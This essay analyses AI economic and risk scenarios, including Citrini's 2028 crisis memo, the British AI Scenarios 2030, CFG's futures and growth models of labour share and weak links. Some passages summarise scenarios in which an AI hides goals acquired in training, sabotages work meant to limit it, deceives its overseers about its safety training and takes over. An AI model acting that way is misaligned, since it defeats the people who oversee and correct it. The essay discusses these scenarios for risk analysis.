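The turning point is less convincing. Citrini calls Mastercard's report for the first quarter of 2027 "the point of no return", yet in that report the company's revenue is up 6% and card purchases are still growing. Investors now realise that AI assistants can bypass card fees. That change may be irreversible for card companies, but more than a year later in the story, Citrini still hopes the government can act before the mortgage market cracks. The phrase therefore doesn't mark the last date for preventing the crisis. The corresponding date in *AI 2027* is much clearer because it marks the end of humans' chances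 of controlling their future.

The economy has been in recession since the spring when the crash comes in November 2027. The crash speeds up the decline, much like the trigger in Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe. It still comes where a story would have its climax, and it includes a line of dialogue from Kevin Warsh as chair of the Federal Reserve.

Nobody in the memo seems able to stop this. Each company acts sensibly, because the ones that AI threatens would be worse off resisting it. The government is still debating payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computing in June 2028. Citrini writes that "the real villain is time" and that the feedback loop may "write the next chapter". These metaphors give time and the feedback loop the role that a reader might expect to go to the members of Congress who failed to pass a bill.

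Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) lists the missing rescue among the scenario's questionable assumptions. Fortune (2026) reported that critics also dispute much of the memo's other economics. Citrini presents the memo as a scenario rather than a prediction and gives no probability. The memo also never describes a 2028 in which Congress acted a year earlier, so readers can't tell how much damage the delay did.

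### Six scores for each future

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a new version of the GO-Science futures from 2023. It rates each of five futures on six uncertainties, from 1 to 5:

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of AI | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution of the best systems | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
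| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Distribution covers how many companies and countries can build the best systems and how many people can use them. Security covers misuse and whether AI stays under human control. The scale runs between plausible extremes for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI well beyond that of 2026.

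The office first used the scores to choose scenarios. For the original set, it took five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It threw out the incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the five that were most varied and informative. In the 2026 version, the office separated labour displacement from adoption, because a country can use AI widely without losing many jobs. The scores are still judgements. Slow Burn, for example, gets a 3 for distribution in its own narrative but a 2 in the annex on changes since the earlier report.

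Each future also has a radar chart, a diagram with six spokes on which the scores form a shape. The charts make it easy to see that two futures differ but hard to see which is better, because a high score is desirable for security but undesirable for labour displacement. The text on the Augmented Growth chart describes that future as "comparatively weaker in Displacement", although a lower score there means that fewer people lose their jobs.

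The charts also don't show timing. In Transformation Economy, adoption is 5 and displacement is 4, but the shape would be the same whether the jobs disappeared in one winter or over four years. Only the narrative dates the upheaval to 2029 onwards.

### The subjects of the sentences

In the Transformation Economy narrative, AI can do most of the work of a remote employee by 2029. Two American companies hold nearly the whole market. British firms automate, and only half of the people they replace find new jobs. Consumers then spend less, which cancels out almost all the growth AI should have brought, and much of the profit goes abroad. Many software businesses and other middlemen also collapse, as they do in Citrini's memo from four months earlier.

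Most of the important sentences in the narrative have abstract nouns as their subjects. "Economic pressures" drive adoption, "varying rates of integration" cause shifts in power, and AI "pushes unemployment to recession-era levels". In one sentence, a "reduction in friction overwhelms institutions". This may mean that courts and planning offices receive more AI-written applications than they can read, but the narrative gives no example.

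It is more informative about how people lose influence at work. Managers still approve the big decisions, but they overrule the AI less and less often. An employer could count how often they overrule it.

Take-Off repeats several of the sentences about jobs word for word, but its section on security makes an AI system a character. The system has secretly acquired goals of its own during training, sabotages work that could limit it, and hides this "through skilful deception". Take-Off doesn't identify the people who might have stopped the system. It says only that concerns "are dismissed" and that the system "was given" control of critical systems.

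*Take-Off* shares many ingredients with *AI 2027*, including an AI with hidden goals, a race with China and a leaked memo. But in *Take-Off* no committee reads the memo and votes, so the story doesn't show who could have chosen differently. It does explain fairly well how a training process that went wrong and a race that discouraged caution caused the danger.

The two narratives also show how little can be learned about an economy from one indicator. A reader who knew only the unemployment rate would probably rank the two economies the wrong way round, because unemployment is higher in Take-Off, where the British economy booms, than in Transformation Economy, where it barely benefits from AI. The office says heavy investment and spending by the rich keep demand up in Take-Off.

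### Futures without odds or a British response

The Government Office for Science did not assign likelihoods to its five scenarios. It reasoned that collecting more data can't settle uncertainty this deep, so officials should prepare for several futures. But a department with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend preparing for each one, and narratives of similar length give it no basis for deciding.

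The office still implies that Open Frontier, where many companies compete, is one of the less likely futures, because it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. It also describes what happens "in most futures". This is a count of the five scenarios, which experts picked partly for their variety, so it mostly reflects their choices rather than how likely an outcome is.

The office also excluded any new policy by the British government. This makes sense because the scenarios are meant for testing policies, and a scenario that already included a retraining scheme would be a poor test of one. But it means that unemployment rises and tax receipts fall while British ministers do nothing, even though foreign governments act. In Take-Off, the Chinese state nationalises its AI sector, and the leading American companies join a partnership with their government. Anyone who read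 the narratives as forecasts would conclude that Britain was helpless.

Officials are supposed to fill the gap themselves. They can put a policy into each future and see where it fails, or pick a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. The Department of Health and Social Care did a version of this by extending the three futures with the most capable AI further in time and interviewing clinicians, regulators and others about what each would mean for patients and staff. Used this way, the scenarios support a counterfactual test that the user carries out.

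The guidance also tells officials to work out what they would measure to learn which future was approaching. The scores don't help much with this, because nobody can look up whether labour displacement has reached 4, and the narrative for that score mentions "recession-era" unemployment without giving a percentage. Citrini's unemployment figure of 10.2% is far more likely to be wrong, but anyone will be able to check it in June 2028.

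### Two endings for each future

Each of CFG's five futures has two endings. The stories mostly follow particular actors, such as unnamed presidents and fictional companies like FrontierAI, but they also move through dated periods and contain many statistics.

In its account of the method, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) lists nine yes-or-no conditions. One is whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, and another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement on AI safety. The conditions allow 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into a handful of scenarios. Like the British office, it declined to say how likely each scenario was.

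The team chose these nine from an initial list of 25. It dropped job loss as "downstream", meaning that it follows largely from how independently AI can work. In Citrini's memo, job loss causes almost everything that happens later. The same indicator can be a result in one scenario and a cause in another, even though a chart of unemployment would look the same in both.

Paired endings ought to show what could have changed the outcome, and some do. In the arms-race story, the ending depends on a leader's choice. China either lands troops on Taiwan, which starts a war, or blockades the island, which leads to a nuclear standoff and then a truce.

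In the story called Plateau, the split comes from a technical result instead. FrontierAI bets on one enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investors pull out but ordinary life improves steadily. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, a research group removes its safeguards, and criminals use the altered model for a wave of hacking. Technical success leads to the worse future, but nobody in the story decides whether the run succeeds. The choices a reader could learn from come later, when the rival publishes its model and governments decline to regulate it.

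CFG's fifth future is also called Take-off, and its AI systems, too, may only be pretending to share their makers' goals. In a few sentences, it describes the people whom the British version leaves out. FrontierAI's executives dismiss the warnings. Researchers who keep asking questions get poor performance reviews and delayed security clearances, and most of them stop asking.

Graphs at the end of the study compare the futures by the computing power of the largest training run and by how much AI research AI can do. The team based these figures on the stories. It assumed that computing power would at first grow 2.5 times a year in Plateau and 3.5 times in Take-off, then adjusted the curves for events in the plot, such as a slowdown after the invasion of Taiwan. CFG acknowledges this and describes the figures as directional. The graphs therefore illustrate the stories and give readers no extra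 reason to believe them.

### Extinction as a line on a chart

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, published in June 2025 by Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the regional banks of the American central bank, charts American economic output per person from 1870 to 2024. The chart also shows several possible paths to 2050, including the end of humanity.

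US income per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, through two world wars and the Great Depression. Four scenarios show how it might change with AI. In the first, the trend continues. In the second, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, which would leave Americans only about 3% richer in 2050 than the trend would. The other two show a "singularity", when AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes rapid and unpredictable. In the benign version, machines learn to produce everything and income rises steeply. In the other, humans die out and income falls to zero.

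Wynne and Derr call both extreme lines hypothetical and see little evidence for either. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objects that the lines are not based on any model or calculation. The criticism is fair, and the chart format makes the problem worse because it puts a line based on 150 years of data on the same axes as lines drawn to illustrate an idea. Readers can learn only from the article's text that they should give the lines different weight.

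Another problem with the extinction line is that its fall to zero makes sense only as a symbol for disaster. Income per person is output divided by population, so it would rise if machines kept producing while people died, and it would be undefined once nobody was left.

The line shows the severity of the risk and almost nothing else about it. The article's explanation, that the machines "become malevolent", would not help anyone prevent the fall. The path is hypothetical, so the date of the fall isn't a forecast either.

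### Reading causes off a dashboard

Indicators are very good at conveying pace. They can show in one sentence an acceleration that a novelist would need many scenes to convey. In Citrini's memo, workers' share of American output falls from 64% to 56% over the fifty years to 2024, and then to 46% in the next four.

The order in which indicators change also partly reflects when the figures are published, not just when events happen. Well-paid people who lose their jobs can live on savings for two or three quarters, so in the memo their spending holds up after the layoffs have begun. Unemployment claims surge only after the recession has started. A reader who assumed that the first bad figure pointed to the first cause would be wrong about how the recession began.

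Even a correct order of events does not establish the cause. Without their references to AI, Citrini's headlines describe slower software sales, fewer job openings, weaker card spending, bad loans and falling house prices. An ordinary recession with a credit crunch could produce all of these in much the same order. Many investors in the memo mistake the crisis for a normal downturn until the crash. The memo connects the decline to AI through the explanations between the figures, such as clients dismissing staff and cancelling their software licences.

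Economists who build real dashboards face the same difficulty. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* discusses indicators that might reveal an economy in which AI drives explosive growth. One is the ratio of capital, such as machines and buildings, to output. This ratio might rise at first, as companies install equipment before it produces much, and fall later, once each machine produces far more. A rise could therefore mean that explosive growth is coming, while a fall could mean either that it has arrived or that it was never coming. To tell which, an economist needs a theory of what companies are doing with the machines.

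## What shares and growth rates can show

Interpreting a falling human share of the economy also requires a theory. Shares of output or spending are measured in money, so they depend on prices as well as on who does the work. AI lowers the price of whatever it can make, and whether this raises or lowers AI's share depends on how buyers respond.

### Cheap goods can shrink as a share

Suppose people buy two kinds of goods, automated ones and ones that humans make. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily buyers switch when one kind becomes cheaper relative to the other. If s is constant, the quantities they buy follow this rule:

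quantity ratio = k × (price ratio)^(−s)

Both ratios divide the figure for automated goods by the figure for human-made ones, and k stands for buyers' tastes. Spending is price times quantity, so multiplying both sides by the price ratio gives:

spending ratio = k × (price ratio)^(1 − s)

Let automated goods start with half of all spending, and let their relative price fall to one hundredth of what it was. If the starting price ratio is 1, k is also 1, and the results are:

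| Elasticity s | Relative quantity of automated goods | Their share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as high | 9% |
| 1 | 100 times as high | 50% |
| 2 | 10,000 times as high | 99% |

In the first row, 0.01 to the power 0.5 is 0.1, so people spend 10 cents on automated goods for every dollar they spend on human-made ones. The automated share is therefore 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. In the last row, they spend $100 on automated goods for every dollar they spend on human-made ones.

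A low elasticity of substitution suits goods that people need together. A hospital that can have its scans read for almost nothing doesn't want a hundred times as many scans per patient. It still needs nurses, and may spend much of the savings on them. A high elasticity suits goods that can replace each other, such as a machine's translation of a contract and a human's.

So the human share of spending could rise from 50% to 91% even as machines' output grew tenfold relative to people's. A writer who shows AI taking over the economy through a rising share of spending has assumed, probably without noticing, that s is above 1 or that AI keeps spreading to new goods. A sector with a small share can also have a lot of power. Everyone in rich countries would starve without farming, though its share of output there has fallen close to zero.

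Computers are a more recent case. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, found that the share of American business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% now. Computing power grew enormously over the same years, but its price fell faster than its use grew. Looking only at this share would give the false impression that the computer revolution peaked with the dot-com boom.

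### Wider automation against falling prices

AI also spreads to new tasks, which the two-goods example leaves out. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, include both effects in one formula. Let b be the fraction of goods that machines make, K the amount of capital (machines, buildings and software) and L the amount of labour. Then:

capital's income ÷ labour's income = (b / (1 − b))^(1 − r) × (K / L)^r

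The exponent r equals 1 − 1/s, so it is negative when s is below 1. Automating more goods raises b, which raises capital's share of income. Accumulating more machines raises K/L, which makes automated goods cheaper and lowers capital's share.

The two effects can cancel out. Suppose s is 0.5, so r is −1, and machines go from making half of all goods to making three quarters. The first part of the formula rises from 1 to 9. If capital per worker also grows ninefold, the second part falls to one ninth, and capital's share stays the same even though the share of goods made by people has halved.

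Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy approaches full automation, but capital's share of income levels off at about a third. Workers still earn about two thirds of income while doing fewer and fewer tasks, because the tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

The outcome depends on how automation spreads, and the three economists admit they don't know enough to settle that. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where machines improve as they gather data, the spread to new tasks raises capital's share even when tasks complement each other. A scenario with a falling human share is therefore possible whether tasks are substitutes or complements, but its author has to explain which tasks firms automate and how fast.

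Workers' share of income is also a poor guide to their pay. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces labour's share of income when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, but it reduces wages only when that elasticity is above about 3. Between those values, workers get a smaller share of income but higher pay. In Citrini's memo, labour's share of output falls from 56% to 46% in four years. If output had grown by 22% in that time, workers' total income would have stayed about the same. The memo's workers are worse off because their wages fall too, which the share alone doesn't show.

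### Three futures on one line

Charles Jones of Stanford, who co-wrote the formula above, has since tried to estimate how much such bottlenecks slow growth. He and Christopher Tonetti call them weak links, tasks so essential that a shortage of one limits everything else. They set s between tasks at 0.3, partly because most studies find a low elasticity between capital and labour.

Even infinite progress on some tasks can add little to GDP when the remaining tasks are weak links. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If machines could do all of that work infinitely well, Jones and Tonetti calculate, GDP would rise by about 2% with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and by less with 0.3. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP would add less than a fifth to GDP with an elasticity of 0.3, but would more than triple it with 0.75. The result therefore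 depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists have estimated from a past in which machines could never do most cognitive work.

The two economists then simulate the long run, with machines improving at roughly their historical pace. They vary only how far automation eventually goes:

| Tasks in the long run | Capital's share of income | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all of them | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
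| The human part shrinks towards zero but never disappears | Stays near 36% | Speeds up gradually |
| 3% always need a person | Falls to zero | Ends up at about 0.5% a year |

In the last row, machines do 97% of the tasks, but their output becomes so cheap that all income goes to people. A chart of the human share of income would show a rise to 100% in the same world where the human share of tasks falls to 3%.

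For the next 75 years, income per person follows almost the same path in all three futures, so even someone with perfect GDP data in 2090 couldn't tell which one was coming. When Jones and Tonetti instead assume that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

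In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to weak links. But life could change a great deal even if growth is slow. In an earlier post, Coey (2025) points out that growth slows in weak-link models because some goods have become so abundant that they hardly count in the total. Software, legal advice and films could be nearly free while GDP still rose by 2% a year, because other services, such as electricians' work, remained scarce.

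### Where the money goes in "Ghost GDP"

Citrini's memo about the 2028 crisis explains why good growth figures can mislead. It uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". Its example is a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that produces what 10,000 office workers in Manhattan used to. Citrini adds that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods.

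Statisticians can measure GDP as output, income or spending, and the three totals are equal by definition. When somebody buys a computing cluster's output, the payment becomes income for the cluster's owners, lenders, suppliers and staff, and for the tax office. Unsold goods also count as spending, because statisticians treat them as investment in inventories.

The company in the memo cuts its staff costs by $30 million a year and spends $15 million more on AI. Half of what its employees lose goes to AI suppliers, who spend it on chips, electricity and engineers or keep it as profit. If the company still sells the same amount, it saves the other $15 million.

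Economist Guy Berger, cited in Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend*, lists four places where such savings can go: profits, lower prices, investment and taxes. If competition forces the company to cut its prices, its customers have $15 million more to spend on other things. If the company keeps the money, the government taxes part of the profit, and the rest can pay for dividends or new equipment. The company could also repay a bank loan, and the bank may or may not lend that money to someone else.

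Other critics consider who gains the money that firms in the memo's other industries lose. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objects that Citrini infers an economy-wide crisis from the troubles of particular firms, although one firm's lost revenue is another's saving. In the memo, AI shopping assistants destroy the profits of the delivery company DoorDash. Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, replies that diners, drivers and restaurant owners would share what DoorDash used to keep, and could spend it.

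The trading firm Citadel Securities made the accounting objection most bluntly in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), published two days after the memo. The firm argued that measured output can't rise while total demand collapses. If GDP goes up, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must have gone up too.

The accounting identity does refute the phrase "Ghost GDP", but it doesn't rule out the recession, because the accounts balance in a depression too. If the people who received the $30 million saved it and nobody borrowed it to invest, shops would sell less, firms would cut production, and output, income and spending would all be equal again at a lower level. The memo's dates mostly fit this. GDP grows in 2026, when companies are investing heavily in data centres, and by the second quarter of 2027 it has fallen for two quarters in a row.

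### Who gets the money

The best defence of the memo is that some people spend or invest more of each dollar than others. In the $30 million example, with made-up spending rates, the employees used to spend 90%, or $27 million. If the new recipients spend or invest only half, demand falls by $12 million. But if the company passes its $15 million on to customers, who spend 90% of it, and the AI suppliers invest all of their $15 million in data centres, demand comes to $28.5 million, slightly more than before.

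Citadel Securities concedes that owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but replies that they still spend or invest some of it. It argues that a lasting collapse would require companies to adopt AI much faster and replace nearly all labour, investment opportunities to disappear, and governments to do nothing. Computing power would also have to stay cheap as demand for it soared. Otherwise it would eventually cost more than a worker, and companies would stop replacing people. This last point is a good answer to Citrini's claim that the loop has no natural brake.

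The list as a whole is a rather strict test. The American economy has gone into recession many times without anything close to total automation, and a two-year slump would be enough to make the memo roughly right. Citadel also cites the labour market of early 2026, when job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier. That is evidence against the early layoffs in the memo, but it doesn't establish what will happen in 2028.

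In *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, accepts the memo's premises for the sake of argument. He thinks the price of AI that replaces $100 of labour would fall from $70 to $7 within a month or two, and later to 70 cents. AI suppliers would capture little of the savings, competition would push consumer prices down, and a worker with a lower salary might live better than before. If demand still fell short, the government could send people money, which is much less likely to cause inflation when the economy is producing more than ever.

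Falling prices help only partly, because debts don't fall with them. The memo's former product manager may pay less for groceries and legal advice, but a $4,000 monthly mortgage payment would stay the same. This makes the memo's mortgage chapter harder to dismiss than its talk of "ghost GDP". Mowshowitz recognises the problem and recommends printing money to reverse the fall in prices. That works only if the government acts in time, which it fails to do in the memo.

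Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports a historical argument for Citrini's view. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this period Engels' pause. The period is good evidence that workers can miss out on growth for decades. But Britain's output kept rising throughout, so it is also evidence against the idea that stagnant wages must bring the economy down.

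Mowshowitz allows one case in which all humans could lose at once. AI systems might keep the gains, formally or in effect, and people would then control a shrinking share of real resources. He expects that to end in an AI takeover. The accounts would still balance because they would include the AI systems' income and spending, and GDP might look excellent.

### Growth may come after control is lost

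In 2020, several years before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people would probably lose control before GDP changed much. Some forecasters at the time dated the arrival of transformative AI by economic growth, for example by the first year world output doubles. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo wrote that they should care about the point of no return, the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI.

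More capable AI would lead to both faster growth and loss of control, but each requires particular abilities and would come some time after them. Kokotajlo saw no reason to expect the two to arrive together. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products, build factories and get past regulators. But a single system might be enough to guide a political faction from behind the scenes, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

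An AI system with bad goals might not need to seize power if it could persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that the people demanding more safeguards were paranoid. Governments could also keep their best AI secret during a cold war, and it would then do little for economic growth.

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was probably too late for anyone else to stop them. World output still seemed to be on its old trend, and its growth took off only around 1850.

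A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* disputed its history, arguing that growth was already extraordinary before 1700, at least in the leading countries. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year. At that rate, the world's population would have multiplied 4,000 times between 5000 B.C. and A.D. 1000, while standard estimates suggest it multiplied about 50 times. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than the world's, and that the example supported him less than he had thought.

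Kokotajlo reports another reply, from Paul Christiano, in a later review of the essay. Christiano argued that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier inventions did, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better systems exist. He still expected growth to accelerate first. Kokotajlo didn't change his mind, though he had never claimed certainty about the order.

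Research on weak links supports Kokotajlo's case, although it addresses a different question. If a few human tasks hold back the whole economy, AI could become very capable while GDP barely moves. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) adds that when tasks complement each other, automating the last few is worth the most, because each one automated removes one of the final bottlenecks. Growth could then stay modest for years and jump at the end. A forecast that AI will add little to growth for twenty years is therefore no reason to think that human control of AI is secure for that long.

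The argument fits a sudden takeover better than gradual disempowerment, which requires companies to adopt AI widely first. That adoption would give GDP more time to change, but GDP would probably rise, and few people see strong growth as a warning.

### From stories to expected losses

GDP forecasts also hide danger by averaging across possible futures. Suppose there is a 99% chance that income in 2050 will be twice what it is today and a 1% chance that everybody will be dead. If income after extinction counts as zero, the average is 1.98 times today's income. The risk of extinction lowers the forecast by only 1%, which would be barely visible on a chart.

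Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, since breaking one link can do great damage. He gives the example of someone who uses an AI skilled at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

Making an input scarcer can change output by a much larger factor than making it more plentiful. In an economy that depends equally on two inputs, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output almost doubles if one input becomes a hundred times more plentiful, while it falls to about a fiftieth if that input becomes a hundred times scarcer.

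An average can't show a loss like that, so analysts have to describe the disaster and estimate how often it might happen. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this for AI in *Dark Speculation*. They worry that analysts assume the worst future disaster will resemble the worst past one, and so give no probability to events they haven't imagined. In their process, one team writes detailed stories of catastrophes, and insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the estimates, and the teams repeat the process with new stories.

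American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A government programme has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in September 2023. The scenario specifies 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. The losses include property damage, lost business and the medical claims of workers in the area.

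The bomber doesn't appear in the story. An underwriter who knows the place, time and physical mechanism of the attack can estimate the damage without knowing the culprit or motive. Estimating how likely the attack is, or working out how to prevent it, would require some idea of who might carry it out.

The simplest model that Carpenter and colleagues use is standard in insurance:

total loss by time t = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

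An insurance model can treat disasters as arriving at random at a steady average rate, each causing some loss. If underwriters estimate that an AI-assisted attack would happen once in 200 years on average and cost $500 billion, the expected loss is $2.5 billion a year, and the chance of at least one attack in a decade is about 5%. With these figures, rather than a story alone, a government could compare the risk with the cost of better security.

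The underwriters' numbers could still be badly wrong, because the events they cover have no historical record. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process can't remove this uncertainty, but they expect the process to limit both exaggerated fears and complacency, because a story with every causal step written out is easier to find fault with than a vague warning.

This method is hard to apply to system-level scenarios. The simple model treats each loss as independent of the others, while in Citrini's memo one loss leads to the next. Gradual disempowerment is harder still, since it has no single event to count and much of the loss isn't financial. Applying the method would first require picking out events within the decline, such as the first year in which a government raises less than a tenth of its revenue from taxing people's wages. An underwriter could at least try to estimate the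 date and probability of such an event.

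## Whether a market or an institution can be a cause

A scenario that sets out to explain how humans lost their influence needs a cause, although an underwriter can estimate the damage from a car bomb without knowing who planted it. In the production web, Andrew Critch's story of companies that automate themselves until humans die out, much of the explanation depends on one sentence, in which companies that don't automate their decisions "begin to fall behind, creating a strong competitive pressure for all companies" to use the software. That sentence doesn't describe anyone making a decision, and philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether a pressure like this can be a cause or only stands in for decisions that the writer hasn't described.

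### A hot flask and a competitive market

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defended such causes in several papers, including *Program Explanation* (1990). In one of their examples, water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. A few molecules broke it, but if they had been elsewhere, others would have hit the glass just as hard, because the water was so hot. They say the temperature "programs for" the crack, much as a computer program ensures a result while the circuits physically produce it.

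Someone could learn how this flask broke by tracking its molecules, but knowing the temperature would let them predict that similar flasks will break too and work out how to prevent it.

Competition could program for automation in the same way. Suppose the manager of a cement company buys Critch's management software after losing a contract to an automated rival. The manager's decision directly caused the purchase. But if that manager had refused, the owners might have appointed another who would buy it, or the customers might have left for the rival.

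This doesn't require a force that overrides managers' decisions, because the cement manager can decide freely and still be predictable. *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023) explains that Jackson and Pettit separate two disputes that people often confuse. One is about whether a person's beliefs and reasoning are independent of the groups the person belongs to. The other is about whether social forces override people's own decisions. Pettit thinks people depend on each other for their ability to reason but still make their own decisions.

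Pettit also has a weaker version of the idea, for cases where the pressure isn't anybody's actual motive. A manager might buy the software because it is fashionable. Competition then explains why the company keeps the software, since dropping it would drive customers away, but not why the company bought it. Similarly, the bumpers on a children's bowling lane explain why nearly every ball reaches the pins, even though they may never touch a ball that rolls straight.

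The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a well-known objection about minds and brains that can also be made about markets. If the managers' decisions fully account for the automation, there is nothing left for competition to cause. Jackson and Pettit accept that the higher-level condition does not itself produce the effect, but argue that it can still be causally relevant. Critics reply that this makes the condition informative, but not a cause. That information may be enough for a government choosing between suing one company and regulating a whole market.

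The analogy has a more practical weakness. A litre of water contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, while some markets contain only three companies. Suppose each company independently has a 30% chance of taking some reckless step. With fifty companies, at least one will almost certainly take it, and removing one company barely changes that. With three, the chance is about 66%, and removing one lowers it to 51%. A pressure is therefore a better explanation of what thousands of employers do than of what three AI labs do.

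### Companies can decide, but markets can't

Critch's sentence also mentions companies, which have a better claim than markets to be actors. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Pettit argue that a group is an agent if it has goals, forms beliefs about the world and acts on both. A company with a working board can meet this standard, and its views may even differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors vote on whether their company must automate:

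| | Rivals are automating | If so, the company must automate to survive | The company must automate to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the board votes on the reasons and then draws the conclusion, the company will automate even though two of its three directors think it needn't. List and Pettit infer that a group's position isn't always the sum of its members' positions. "The company decided to automate" can therefore be literally true, and a writer who replaced it with the directors' private opinions would get the story wrong.

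A market has no procedure for forming a view about automation and acting on it, so "the market decided" is only a metaphor. States are harder to classify. A cabinet can adopt a policy, but a state also includes courts, ministries and local councils that often disagree. When Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that comes to see its citizens as a threat, a reader can reasonably ask which body reached that view, and by what procedure.

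### A process that outlasts its participants

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch says that treating processes like the production web as agents would cause more confusion than it is worth, even though they outlast their participants. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and comments online as tkgilbert, says that to explain a failure involving such a process, it helps more to know which roles exist in a market, such as monopolies, regulators and unions, than to know what any particular firm might do.

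Critch suggests that a process is robust because a control loop keeps it going. A thermostat, for example, is a control loop that turns the heating on whenever the room gets too cold. In the production web, the control loop is competition, which removes slower ways of producing things and keeps faster ones. Slower companies lose business whether companies automate their managers or their engineers first.

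His second example is a war between two countries that build systems to detect attacks and threaten to annihilate each other if attacked. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, human officers have orders to retaliate when the system reports an attack. In both versions, a false alarm kills everyone. Better detectors would make a false alarm less likely, but the policy of answering threats with threats is also a cause, and replacing the machines with officers doesn't remove it.

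Critch offers two explanations of the extinction in his story. One is that many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part. The other is that competition to produce more gradually excluded humans. He considers these as compatible as chemistry and biology, but the first suggests giving every AI system and company a strong aversion to harming humans, while the second suggests reducing competition. He also thinks it can be easier to change a process than a participant, just as it may be easier to persuade a group of friends to eat elsewhere than to keep one of them away from a restaurant.

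### From a pressure to a decision

In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster criticised social scientists who explain a practice by its benefits to some larger system without showing how those benefits keep the practice going. Biologists can point to natural selection, but social scientists have to find an equivalent. Critch's loop meets this standard fairly well, because companies that lose customers do shrink and close. However, the loop favours fast production only as long as somebody buys the products, and the story is vague about who its later customers are, which leaves a gap in the mechanism.

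In *Social Mechanisms* (1998), the sociologists Peter Hedström and Richard Swedberg argued more generally that the elementary causes in social science are always individual people, and that a good explanation refers to what those people do and why. They distrusted statistical results such as "class affects income" because they thought a large effect of this kind may mostly measure how much of the underlying process the researcher failed to describe. The same suspicion applies to a scenario in which "automation raises unemployment" without any account of what employers do.

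The demand also arises outside sociology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, a mechanistic explanation accounts for the behaviour of a whole through the causal relations among its parts, such as the pistons and camshaft in a car engine.

James Coleman, another sociologist, drew a diagram of what such an explanation needs in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). It starts with a social condition, goes down to individuals and comes back up to a new social condition. Coleman illustrated it with Max Weber's argument that Protestantism helped to create capitalism:

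| Step | Weber's argument | The production web |
|---|---|---|
| A social condition | A society adopts Protestant doctrine | Automated companies undercut the others |
| Its effect on individuals | Believers come to value hard work and thrift | Managers elsewhere expect to lose contracts, and perhaps their jobs |
| What the individuals do | They work hard and reinvest their earnings | They buy the software and let it direct their staff |
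| The combined result | A capitalist economy | An industry with few human decisions left |

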